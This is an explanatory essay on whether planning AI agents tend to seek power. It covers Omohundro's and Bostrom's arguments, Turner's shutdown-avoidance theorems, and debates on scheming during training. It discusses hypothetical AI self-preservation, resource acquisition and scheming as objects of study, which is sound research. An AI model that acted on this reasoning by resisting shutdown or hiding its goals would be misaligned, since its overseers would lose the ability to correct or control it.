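# Does Power-Seeking Follow from Planning Itself? Instrumental Convergence without Counting Goals

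## What instrumental convergence claims, and three ways to argue for it

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal only because that goal helps with something else. Writers on AI risk use the claim to argue that a capable AI system could come into conflict with people even if nobody gave it a hostile purpose.

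Suppose one AI agent has the final goal of winning as many games of chess as possible, and another has the final goal of making as many diamonds as possible. These goals are unrelated, but both agents have a use for money, because the chess player wins more games if it can rent more processors and the diamond maker makes more diamonds if it can buy more presses. Both also need working computers to run on. And if someone switches either agent off, it stops winning games or making diamonds. So both agents can end up pursuing money, working hardware and survival without valuing any of them for its own sake.

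The chess player comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In a March 2008 talk in Memphis, later posted as a transcript, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that unless its designers took great care, a chess robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The paper behind the talk, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), appeared in a conference volume in February 2008 and is the usual starting point for the discussion. It argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro calls these the "basic AI drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

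"Drive" is a slightly unfortunate word. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who named instrumental convergence, objects to it in a footnote, pointing out that people have no drive to fill out tax returns but do it because the trouble that follows if they don't would get in the way of most other things they want. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same point with plane tickets, which people buy because they want to go somewhere, not because they enjoy buying them. Similarly, the chess robot doesn't need a survival instinct, only a goal and some ability to see how being off would affect that goal.

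*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives the standard definition. An instrumental value is convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, and if this is true for a "wide range of final goals" and in many different situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values, and discusses five of them: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources.

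The phrase "wide range of final goals" builds a quantity into the definition, which raises the questions of how wide the range must be and how anyone would measure it. The inference at the end is a separate problem. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will actually pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law, so it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank given the chance. The most worrying arguments about AI require a much stronger claim, that agents will pursue such things to the point of disempowering humanity.

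Much of the later literature treats money, hardware and survival as forms of power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) explains that they belong together because a dead agent can no longer influence what happens, while money and energy help with many different projects. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses a similar definition, the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. The formal results make the idea precise in importantly different ways.

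### Planners, goals and horizons

A planner is a system that chooses actions by predicting their consequences and comparing them with a goal. Since consequences are usually uncertain, decision theorists describe each option as a lottery, a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A utility function represents the goal by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. To evaluate a lottery, the planner multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results to get the lottery's expected utility.

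Suppose the diamond maker assigns utility 1 to ten diamonds, 0.5 to four and 0 to none. A risky process gives ten diamonds with probability 0.6 and otherwise none, so its expected utility is 0.6. A safe process certain to give four has expected utility 0.5, so the planner chooses the risky one. If it assigned utility 0.7 to four diamonds, it would choose the safe process. The procedure doesn't restrict which outcomes get high utility, so a planner could assign it to diamonds, human welfare or its own destruction.

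Real AI systems may not work like this, but Omohundro thought that advanced ones would come to. He argued that an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting resources, and that others can exploit it. A system able to inspect itself would try to remove such faults. Tarsney adopts expected-utility maximisation as the standard assumption but doubts that arguments like Omohundro's establish it. Bostrom notes that an agent loses little by leaving some inconsistencies in place if it doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit them.

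Most interesting plans involve more than one choice, so researchers need a model of how choices follow one another. The most common is the Markov decision process, which lists the states the world can be in, the moves available in each state, and the state each move leads to (or the probability of each state it might lead to). The next state depends only on the current state and move, not on how the agent got there. A reward function gives each state a number, just as a utility function does for outcomes, and a policy is a rule that picks a move in every state.

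Rewards that arrive at different times need a common scale. A discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward. If a policy takes the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its value is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount factor γ largely determines the planner's horizon, which is how far ahead it weighs consequences. A reward ten steps away counts about a thousandth as much as the same reward now if γ = 0.5, and about nine tenths as much if γ = 0.99.

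The chess robot can be modeled with two states, On and Off. When on, it can stay on or let someone switch it off. Once off, it stays off. It wins a game in each step it spends in On, for a reward of 1, and gets 0 for each step in Off. Staying on forever has a value of 1/(1 − γ), and going off after one game has a value of 1. The difference is γ/(1 − γ), which is 0 games at γ = 0, one at 0.5, nine at 0.9 and ninety-nine at 0.99. A robot that gives no weight to the future is therefore indifferent to being switched off, while a far-sighted one with γ = 0.99 would give up dozens of games to avoid it.

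If the robot instead gets 1 for each step in Off and nothing in On, the same arithmetic favors switching off at once, and the advantage grows as the robot looks further ahead. In both cases, a longer horizon raises the stakes but does not determine whether the robot stays on or switches off.

### Three arguments

Bostrom is interested in instrumental convergence as a way to predict what a superintelligent machine would do. He also defends the orthogonality thesis, on which more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. That thesis seems to leave little basis for prediction. But as J. Dmitri Gallow observes, Bostrom is more confident about such a machine's means than about its ends. There are at least three ways to defend this confidence, and writers on the subject often fail to distinguish them.

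One is a goal-counting argument: most possible goals favour power, so an agent whose goal is unknown probably has a goal that favours power. Tarsney makes this precise by imagining an agent with a randomly generated utility function. The randomness represents our ignorance, so any assignment of utilities to outcomes must be as likely as the same utilities reshuffled among the outcomes. Turner and colleagues use such reshuffles to prove theorems about what holds for most reward functions. Arbital's version is less formal. It considers all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple language, keeps those that could serve as workable utility functions, and calls a strategy convergent if at least 90% of them seem to favour it. Arbital presents the 90% threshold as arbitrary and judges whether a strategy meets it by intuition, without an actual count.

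The single-goal argument is about what planning well over a long horizon requires for one goal, rather than for a pool of goals. In a very simple version, Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that an agent whose goal is to play good chess should try not to be turned off, because it cannot play once it is off. Bostrom argues for self-preservation in the same way. An agent whose final goal extends some way into the future can often do more for that goal if it is still around, so it has a reason to stay around.

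How much survival matters to an agent depends on the scope of its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and adds that survival helps a coffee-fetcher only until the coffee arrives. Goals of broader scope lead to instrumental goals on a larger scale and over a longer time.

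The plan-counting argument fixes a task instead of a goal. The claim, called success-conditioned convergence, is that most plans that would achieve a very hard task, such as a major scientific advance, involve gaining power in dangerous ways. Because this claim is about the proportion of plans, it can be true or false regardless of what proportion of goals favour power.

An argument can easily slide from one of these to another. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, starts from the premise that "most goals require physical and computational resources", then drops the "most" and concludes that a rational system will develop instrumental goals related to resources. Bostrom's own paper gives a definition that covers many goals, but defends self-preservation by reasoning from a single goal.

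### What each would predict about a particular system

Suppose a company has trained an AI system to manage the supply of medicines to hospitals, and somebody wants to know whether the system will try to gain power.

The goal-counting argument gives a probability that applies only if we know nothing about the system's goal that distinguishes it from the other goals counted. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, the companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares AI systems to drivers with different destinations, almost all of whom must sometimes stop for fuel. It is reasonable to expect this of an unknown driver, but much less reasonable if we know the driver is only going round the corner. Arbital acknowledges this limit with the example of someone who treasures a particular oak tree. That person won't cut it down for wood, even if most of the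 other utility functions they might have had would favour doing so. Arbital treats a convergence claim as a description of the space of possible agents, not a forecast of what any laboratory will build. Bostrom's definition goes further by including an inference about what agents are likely to pursue.

The single-goal argument can give a firmer prediction, but it depends on several conditions. If the system is a planner, its goal is to keep the hospitals supplied for years, and being switched off would interfere with that, then it has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever goals other systems have. Anyone making this argument has to establish each condition and also check the alternatives. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 ticket to San Francisco would get a traveller there, but nobody should expect the traveller to buy it when a $400 ticket does the same. A power-gaining step has to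 be better than the other available steps, not just better than doing nothing. If the system values several things, the comparison has to include any damage to the others, as Thorstad's bank example shows. Even then, the argument predicts a type of step rather than the particular means, and Bostrom accepts that a superintelligent agent might find means that no human would think of.

According to the plan-counting argument, if a system accomplishes something hard enough, its plan probably involved gaining power. The argument doesn't apply to a system that fails or whose task is easy, and routine deliveries of medicine may well be easy in the relevant sense. It also requires that the system's way of finding plans resemble a random draw from the successful ones, closely enough that plans of the common kind are likely to be chosen.

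These differences determine how strongly the main objection applies to each argument. Critics of instrumental convergence reply that nobody picks an AI system's goals at random from the possible ones, since developers train the system and training favours some goals over others. This directly challenges the goal-counting argument, which depends on treating the system's goal as a draw from a pool of possible goals. Defenders of that argument then need to give some reason to think that training resembles such a draw.

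The single-goal argument avoids the critics' objection as long as its conclusion is limited to that one goal. It doesn't extend to every goal, because the robot whose reward is in Off can plan well and will go straight to the switch. One reply is to find choices that are at least as good as the alternatives for every goal in some large class, which would require no counting. Another is to call this robot a rare exception, but that requires counting goals again. The plan-counting argument makes no assumption about how common any goal is, but it does count plans, so the critics can similarly ask whether a trained system, searching for a way to do its task, selects plans in anything like the proportions in which they exist.

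## How the main power-seeking theorem works and what it counts

Goal-counting arguments usually depend on someone's impression of what most goals would favour. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* replaces that impression with a theorem. Turner and colleagues fix the rules of an environment, vary the reward function, and ask which moves are optimal for most of the reward functions. The result is easy to misread because "most" has a technical meaning, which a small example makes easier to see.

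### Options as visit counts

Suppose an agent in a state called Start has two moves. It can shut down, which takes it to Off, where it stays forever. Or it can continue, which takes it to A, where it can either stay forever or move to B and stay there.

A Markov decision process normally includes a reward function, but Turner and colleagues leave it out at first and describe each policy only by where it takes the agent. A policy's visit distribution lists how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted just as later rewards are. With γ = 0.9, the discounted visits under any policy add up to ten, and policies differ only in how those visits are divided among the states.

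| Policy | Start | Off | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue and stay in A | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Continue and move to B | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

A policy's visit distribution lists its discounted visits to each state. Multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding the results gives the policy's value. This equals the usual discounted sum of rewards, but it separates what the environment permits from what the agent wants. The visit distributions available from a state are the agent's options there. Turner and colleagues ignore options that are not uniquely best under any reward function, such as shuttling forever between two rooms when the agent could stay in the better one.

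### Power as average achievable value

To measure the power that a state s gives the agent, take a probability distribution over reward functions. For each reward function R, work out V\*(s, γ), the value of the best policy that starts from s. Subtract R(s), because the agent is already in s and gets that reward whatever it does next. Then average over the reward functions and rescale:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

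The factor at the front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1 and puts it on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in Off gets the reward for Off forever, so the power of Off is the average of one such number, 1/2. An agent in A can stay in whichever of A and B has the higher reward, so the power of A is the average of the larger of two such numbers, 2/3. A third state to choose from would raise it to 3/4. In this environment, continuing therefore leads to more power than shutting down for every discount factor.

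This definition can overstate an agent's power because it assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every reward function. Turner and colleagues point out that, by this definition, a person choosing a lottery ticket has the power to win the lottery, because one of the available tickets is the winning one. They also give a variant that uses only policies the agent knows how to find. Under this variant, an agent that learns more about its environment gains power without moving.

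Power also depends on the distribution we start with. If we are certain that the agent gets 1 for each step in Off and nothing anywhere else, then Off has a power of 1 and A has a power of 0. So we have to qualify the claim that A gives the agent more power than Off, and the theorem does this by comparing the options themselves.

### Copies and swaps

One state's options contain a copy of another's if we can swap state labels in pairs so that every option at the second state becomes an option at the first. With γ = 0.9, an agent in Off has one option, ten visits to Off. An agent in A can make ten visits to A, or one to A and nine to B. Swapping the labels "Off" and "A" turns the only option in Off into the option of staying in A. So the options in A contain a copy of the options in Off, plus one more.

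If a reward function makes shutting down strictly better than continuing, swapping its rewards for Off and A makes continuing strictly better. Staying in A then gives the agent what Off used to give, while shutting down gives it only what staying in A used to give. Two different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favours shutdown has its own partner that favours continuing. The reward functions that favour shutdown therefore can't be in the majority.

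Turner and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove two results. If the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, then the state with more options has at least as much power under most distributions. And if the options that follow one move contain a copy of those that follow another, then the move with more options is at least as likely to be optimal under most distributions. The second result also requires that the agent has no third route to the states that follow these two moves.

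### What "most" means

We can see what the theorem counts from a reward function that gives 3 to Off, 2 to A and 1 to B. There are six ways to assign those values to the three states. We can keep the reward for Start fixed, since the agent gets it whatever it does.

| Off | A | B | Best policy at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Continue and stay in A |
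| 2 | 1 | 3 | Continue and move to B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Continue and stay in A |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Continue and move to B |

Continuing is best in four assignments and shutting down is best in two. The theorem guarantees only that continuing is best in at least as many assignments as shutting down, and the two are equal when the agent is short-sighted. If γ is below 0.5, an agent that values Off at 2, A at 1 and B at 3 shuts down to get 2 immediately instead of spending a step in A to reach B. Each option is then best in three assignments.

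So "most" means most reshufflings of a reward function, or of a distribution over reward functions. The theorem holds for every distribution, not just a uniform one, and this includes a distribution that puts all its probability on a single known reward function. If we know that our agent has the values in the top row, the theorem still applies and the agent still shuts down. We learn from the theorem only that four of the six ways of assigning those values would have led the agent to continue.

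Turning "four in six" into "a probability of two thirds" requires assuming that the six assignments are equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their "most" counts every reshuffling equally, although some may be more likely than others in practice. The count becomes a probability if the distribution stays the same after every reshuffling, a condition that Tarsney imposes from the start. Independent random rewards between 0 and 1 satisfy this condition. With those rewards, the probability that continuing is optimal in the small environment is 1/2 + γ/6, which is one half for an agent that ignores everything after the next step and close to two thirds for a very far-sighted one.

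This premise is easy to forget. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the theorem and argues that an agent "would very probably resist correction" because most agent goals conflict with ours. This is a claim about probability, so it is open to the critics' objection that training does not reshuffle values at random.

### Conditions and limits

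The theorem is about optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, where the agent always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues accept that many real tasks don't meet these conditions and that learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expect the main conclusions to generalise.

The symmetry condition is also quite demanding. Suppose that continuing first took the agent through a corridor where it couldn't stop. Shutting down would still give nine visits to Off, but continuing would now give at most 8.1 visits to A. No relabelling turns 9 into 8.1, so one extra step destroys the copy. Irregular randomness in the environment can also destroy it.

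For this reason, another version of the theorem covers an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Rewards along the way don't affect that average, so we can ignore the corridor and compare only the places (or repeating cycles) where the agent could end up. In Pac-Man, walking into a nearby ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions keep thousands of possible endings open. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's normal scoring.

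The move that leads to more power is not always the better one, however. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where one move leads to a state from which the agent can reach three endings, and another leads to a state from which it can reach only two of those three. With random rewards, the first state has a power of 3/4 and the second has a power of 2/3. But the move to the second state is optimal with probability 2/3, because going through the first state is a detour unless the agent wants the third ending.

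The paper also goes beyond its theorems, which concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they say this is an extrapolation. Thorstad objects that power in their sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever those are, and an agent might want to be well placed to help humanity or save the whales.

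### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) largely removes the theorem's reliance on optimal behaviour, which no real system achieves. It considers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and produces a choice, possibly with some randomness. The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if some reshuffle of the parameters turns every one that leads to death into one that leads to survival. If there are n such reshuffles and their results never coincide, then at least n times as many parameter settings lead to survival as to death. This also settles a conjecture from the earlier paper. If a move to the right opens up 500 times as many options as a move to the left, at least 500 times as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

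They illustrate this with a Pac-Man who can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, which have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. As in the table above, there are six assignments, and a utility maximiser avoids the ghost in four. But so does an agent that *minimises* utility, since it goes to the ghost only in the two assignments where the ghost has the lowest value. An agent that usually picks better outcomes but sometimes makes mistakes gives the same four-to-two split. A satisficer, which picks at random among outcomes that are good enough, gives a different split. If "good enough" means a utility of at least 3, it is more likely to survive than to die in two assignments and equally likely to do either in the other four. Even an agent that ignores its utilities and picks an ending at random survives two times out of three.

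This makes the theorem more general, but I think it is also a reason not to read it as a result about good planning, since a utility minimiser and a random picker have much the same tendency as an ideal planner.

 What drives the result is that there are two ways to survive and only one way to die.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because part of what makes them impressive is that people can direct them to many different outcomes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of traps and treasure, an early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of reward function can train it to leave. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much better and can be directed almost anywhere. On this view, competence lets a planner reach the outcomes that require power, which then outnumber the others in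 the count.

The conclusion is still about most parameter settings, and it depends on what we reshuffle. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die unless it goes down the ladder. If we reshuffle rewards among final outcomes, most assignments favour going down, because that keeps more outcomes available. If we reshuffle rewards among the five possible first actions instead, four fifths of the assignments favour one of the other actions, and the player dies. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying and less useful in practice. That seems right, but it is a judgement about which goals are realistic and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

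### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the premise that turns a count into a probability and asks what follows. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents its desires by giving a number to each way the world could turn out. Sia's desires are random in the sense that we expect every possible world to satisfy it equally well, a world is as likely to exceed this average by a given amount as to fall short by the same amount, and knowing how much Sia likes some worlds doesn't help us predict how much it likes the others. The worlds include Sia's own choices, so it could, for instance, dislike interrupting its calculation of the digits of π to gather resources.

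Given any two acts with definite consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. This is consistent with the four-to-two count. In the table of six assignments, Off beats A in three rows and B in three rows, but it beats both in only two. Continuing is better in the other four because it lets the agent pick the better of A and B.

With more than two acts, or with several choices in a row, Gallow finds three biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance, at least if Sia's desires follow a bell curve. The expected utility of an act with many possible results is an average over many desires, and averages tend to land near the middle, so an act with one certain result is more likely to be the best of all (and also the worst). Another bias is towards keeping its present desires. If changing them would commit Sia to taking prize a, while keeping them would let it choose between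 a and b, then keeping them lets Sia take the better of the two prizes instead of only a.

The last bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered one prize a day for five days, and taking a prize ends the game. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, Sia waits on the first day with probability four fifths. This is essentially the theorem about keeping options open, with a probability distribution added.

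Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or cognitive enhancement, which are the other items on Bostrom's list. Keeping options open can conflict with survival. For example, suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent that picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play. This conflict didn't arise in the small environment because shutting down was the only way to lose options there, whereas in this game the safe choice loses them too.

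The biases can also have opposite effects. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow observed that power-seeking plans are more numerous, which favours them, but also less predictable, which counts against them. Gallow had no idea which effect would be stronger in a realistic case. An act can also be more likely than its rivals and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

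### Dreamland

If the theorem's conclusion depends on the number of outcomes, we should be able to change the conclusion by changing that number. Thorstad proposes changing it by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Once inside, the agent can get from any state to any other in one step, and each state represents some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

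Suppose Dreamland has five states. With A and B there are seven, and the values 1 to 7 can be assigned to them in 5,040 ways. The highest value falls in Dreamland in 3,600 of these, or five sevenths. An agent with γ = 0.9 is patient enough to go wherever the highest value is, so entering Dreamland is best in five sevenths of the assignments, whereas shutting down was best in only a third. The theorem gives the same result, since the options in Dreamland now contain a copy of the options in A. The agent's planning ability has not changed, and neither have A and B.

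Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would go into Dreamland, the danger is easy to fix, because developers could give their agents a Dreamland and teach them about it. Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the Dreamland states are all much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but it means that we can predict little about what an agent will do from the number of states. We would then have little reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown just because it is a single state.

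The best reply is probably to accept the second option and count something other than states. Turner and Tadepalli already do this in part of their discussion of *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the reward depends on which items the player is carrying instead of on the exact screen image. They then reshuffle the values of the items. Two screens that show the same items get the same reward, so adding more such screens makes no difference. Similarly, an agent that wants diamonds will find none in any Dreamland state, so all five states share a single value. If A and B differ in ways that matter to the agent, the count goes back to four to two.

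This reply is reasonable, since most goals that worry people are about the outside world, not about which sheep the agent is counting, but it weakens the result. When Turner and Tadepalli count screens, the ratio in favour of leaving the first room is enormous, because far more screens are outside it. When they count items instead, for an algorithm that can explore a few nearby rooms, swapping the values of a key and a sword shows only that leaving does at least as well as staying.

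The reply also requires someone to decide, before counting, which differences between outcomes a goal could depend on. Treating every state as different favours Dreamland, while treating all the harmless states as one favours continuing. To choose between these, a defender has to know something about what the agent is likely to value, but the counting argument was appealing because it seemed to work without such knowledge.

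## Whether the count says anything about goals that come from training

Suppose a developer has trained an AI system and wants to know whether it will let people shut it down. The permutation theorem shows that, in many environments, most reshufflings of a reward function favour staying on. To conclude that this system will probably try to stay on, the developer must also assume that the system has a goal and plans for it reasonably well, and that training is roughly as likely to produce any one reshuffling of the system's values as any other.

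"Roughly" leaves some room for error. Suppose that n reshufflings favour staying on for every one that favours shutdown, and that training makes each goal that favours shutdown k times as likely as each goal that favours staying on. The probability that the system favours staying on is then

n/(n + k)

In the small environment with Off, A and B, n = 2, so the probability is two thirds if training is impartial (k = 1). It falls to a half at k = 2 and to one in eleven at k = 20. If n were 500, the conclusion would still hold easily at k = 20. So the premise that training is impartial can be somewhat false without weakening the conclusion much, as long as k is small compared with n.

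The theorem gives a lower bound on n but no information about k. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* first argues that many goals give an agent reason to seek power, then argues separately that training would reinforce such goals. Much of the dispute about counting arguments is about how large k is and whether anyone can estimate it without studying how training works.

### Values that could easily have been different

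Thorstad argues that reshuffled values are "motivationally inert". Imagine an agent that can shut down, enter a room on its left or enter one on its right. There are eight states: shutdown, the starting point, three in the left room and three in the right. The agent values them, in that order, at (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1), so it shuts down. If we swap the first value with the last, the agent goes right. If we swap the first with the fourth, it goes left. Most reshufflings would similarly send the agent into one of the rooms, but the agent with the original values still shuts down, because facts about reshuffled values don't motivate it.

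The count could still matter as a claim about luck, if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other sets of values. A developer who trains many similar agents should then expect many of them to avoid shutdown. Thorstad doubts this too, and gives the example of meeting an old woman who wants to cross the street. Thorstad values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. A different upbringing could conceivably have reversed those numbers, but it isn't plausible that this could easily have happened. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 ways to assign the four values, 18 of which favour a crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

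This objection to counting is a good one where training bears directly on the choice. Most people, for example, are brought up not to rob old women. But an AI system may face choices unlike any in its training, and it is more plausible that its values could have come out differently in those cases. Thorstad accepts that this happens to some degree, citing an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems learn from broader data. He also reports that GPT-4o gave the right moral reasons for refusing when asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. That is evidence that the model can identify the right choice, but weaker evidence that it would act on it.

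### How strong the bias of training can be

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) gives the best evidence that k can be enormous. It criticizes an argument about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can gain power and pursue other ends later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, had argued that a very wide range of goals would lead a system to scheme and still earn high reward, while a system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do as well. On this argument, other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

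Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument about overfitting, where a neural network fits the examples it trained on but fails on new ones. They consider a network learning to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trains on 992 problems. A function that gets those 992 right can give any answer to the rest, so one drawn at random from all such functions would get about one in 20,000 new problems right. The fraction of these functions that get even half of the new problems right is so small that standard high-precision software rounds it to zero. By the logic of the counting argument, the network should fail on new problems, but networks trained on this task generalise to them.

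Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new data. Many of these bad networks have parameters close to those of good ones, yet ordinary training still produced a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

So the bias of training can overwhelm almost any ratio that a count produces, but the addition example doesn't show which goals the bias favours. Carlsmith replies to the essay that if networks generalise because training prefers functions of some type, we need to know what the type is and whether schemers belong to it. Defining the type as "functions that behave consistently on old and new data" won't obviously exclude schemers, because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout.

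Belrose and Pope suggest that networks behave like collections of shallower networks, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. They also suggest that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly on a subtle cue. The first suggestion looks weaker for systems that write out their reasoning, since even a shallow network can follow a long argument one written step at a time. Both suggestions are the right kind of evidence because they are about what training does. But they seem too weak to support Belrose and Pope's conclusion that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, since showing that an argument for scheming fails does not by itself make scheming improbable.

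### Why Turner gave up the inference

Turner no longer treats the power-seeking theorems as evidence about trained systems. In a March 2024 memo, Turner cited both papers as examples of irrelevant counting arguments and regretted the thousands of hours spent on them.

Part of the reason is that Turner has changed his mind about reward. Theorems about optimal policies are relevant to training if training produces agents that try to maximise their reward. He now thinks this misdescribes the usual algorithms, in which reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network's parameters. Rewarding a system for winning at chess makes the behaviour that led to wins more likely, but it doesn't follow that the system's goal is to win, let alone to receive reward.

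Turner also came to accept a criticism from Richard Ngo, who co-wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, so studying such policies could mislead people about real agents. The goals that networks tend to learn may also look nothing like the set of possible reward functions. Training might, for instance, work well for producing agents that follow rules but poorly for producing ones that plan towards distant outcomes. Turner at first compared this criticism to complaining that physicists model cows as spheres, but later called his failure to listen a serious error.

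Turner's concession has two limits. Turner's scepticism was about systems that developers mostly train to imitate text and then lightly adjust, and Turner agreed that long training for autonomous work could be a very bad idea. Turner also still thinks the theorems are informative about a system that plans using its own internal utility function. Planners fit that description, so the open question for them is how training sets the utility function.

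### Counting only the goals that fit the training

Carlsmith's main reply is that the overfitting analogy considers the wrong set of possibilities, because it counts all the functions that fit some data. Carlsmith imagines a very capable model that has trained on long, varied tasks, understands its situation, and earns high reward because it is pursuing some goal. The question is then which goal the model has, among those that would have earned it such high reward. Carlsmith thinks many of these goals would make the model scheme, knows of no strong reason to think training avoids them, and therefore gives the possibility of scheming substantial weight.

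To support this, Carlsmith describes a man called Bob who ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing else, we should take seriously the idea that Bob ate Chinese food. Learning that he chose golf last week, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, shouldn't change our view of what he ate much, but evidence that he loves Mexican food should. Carlsmith accepts that evidence about the biases of training would similarly override the count, and that the argument is not rigorous.

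The analogy is helpful, but goals, unlike restaurants, don't come in ready-made units, and we don't already know anything about how they are chosen.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the narrower pool of goals exactly in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. A goal, represented as a reward function, is compatible with training if the agent's choice in every state it visited during training was the best one under that function. The agent then enters a new state. From there it can shut down or do something else, but it can't return to any state it visited in training.

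Suppose the agent can shut down or go to any of four rooms and stay there. In the model, shutdown ends everything, so the agent collects the shutdown reward once, but it collects a room's reward at every step it stays. With γ = 0.9, staying in a room forever is worth ten times the room's reward, so shutting down is best only if its reward is at least ten times that of the best room.

Any compatible goal that favours shutdown can be changed by swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for one of the rooms, and the agent will then go to that room instead. Each of the four possible swaps gives a different goal. The agent never visited any of these states in training, so Krakovna and Kramar treat each new goal as fitting the training just as well as the old one. For every compatible goal that favours shutdown, there are therefore at least four that don't. With n suitable places to stay, at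 least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. They get this result by applying Turner and Tadepalli's theorem to the smaller pool of goals. A longer horizon strengthens the result because it makes more places worth returning to.

The bound can greatly understate the effect. If the five rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown is best in only one case in 50,000. In the earlier model, where an agent that shuts down keeps receiving the reward for Off forever, shutdown would be best in one case in five. Most of the difference arises because the agent now receives the shutdown reward only once. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, so staying on never lowers the agent's total reward. An agent whose goal penalised every further step of operation would shut down at once.

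For the swaps to leave the training behaviour unchanged, the agent must also have been unable to reach the swapped states by choosing differently in training. If it could have reached one, raising that state's reward might make a different choice better than the one it made, and the new goal would no longer fit the training behaviour.

### The draw that remains

The largest remaining assumption, which Krakovna and Kramar state openly, is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. This is a considerable improvement on drawing from all possible goals, because it keeps whatever training has settled. But everything training left open is still chosen at random, so we are again assuming that k is about 1, this time among the compatible goals.

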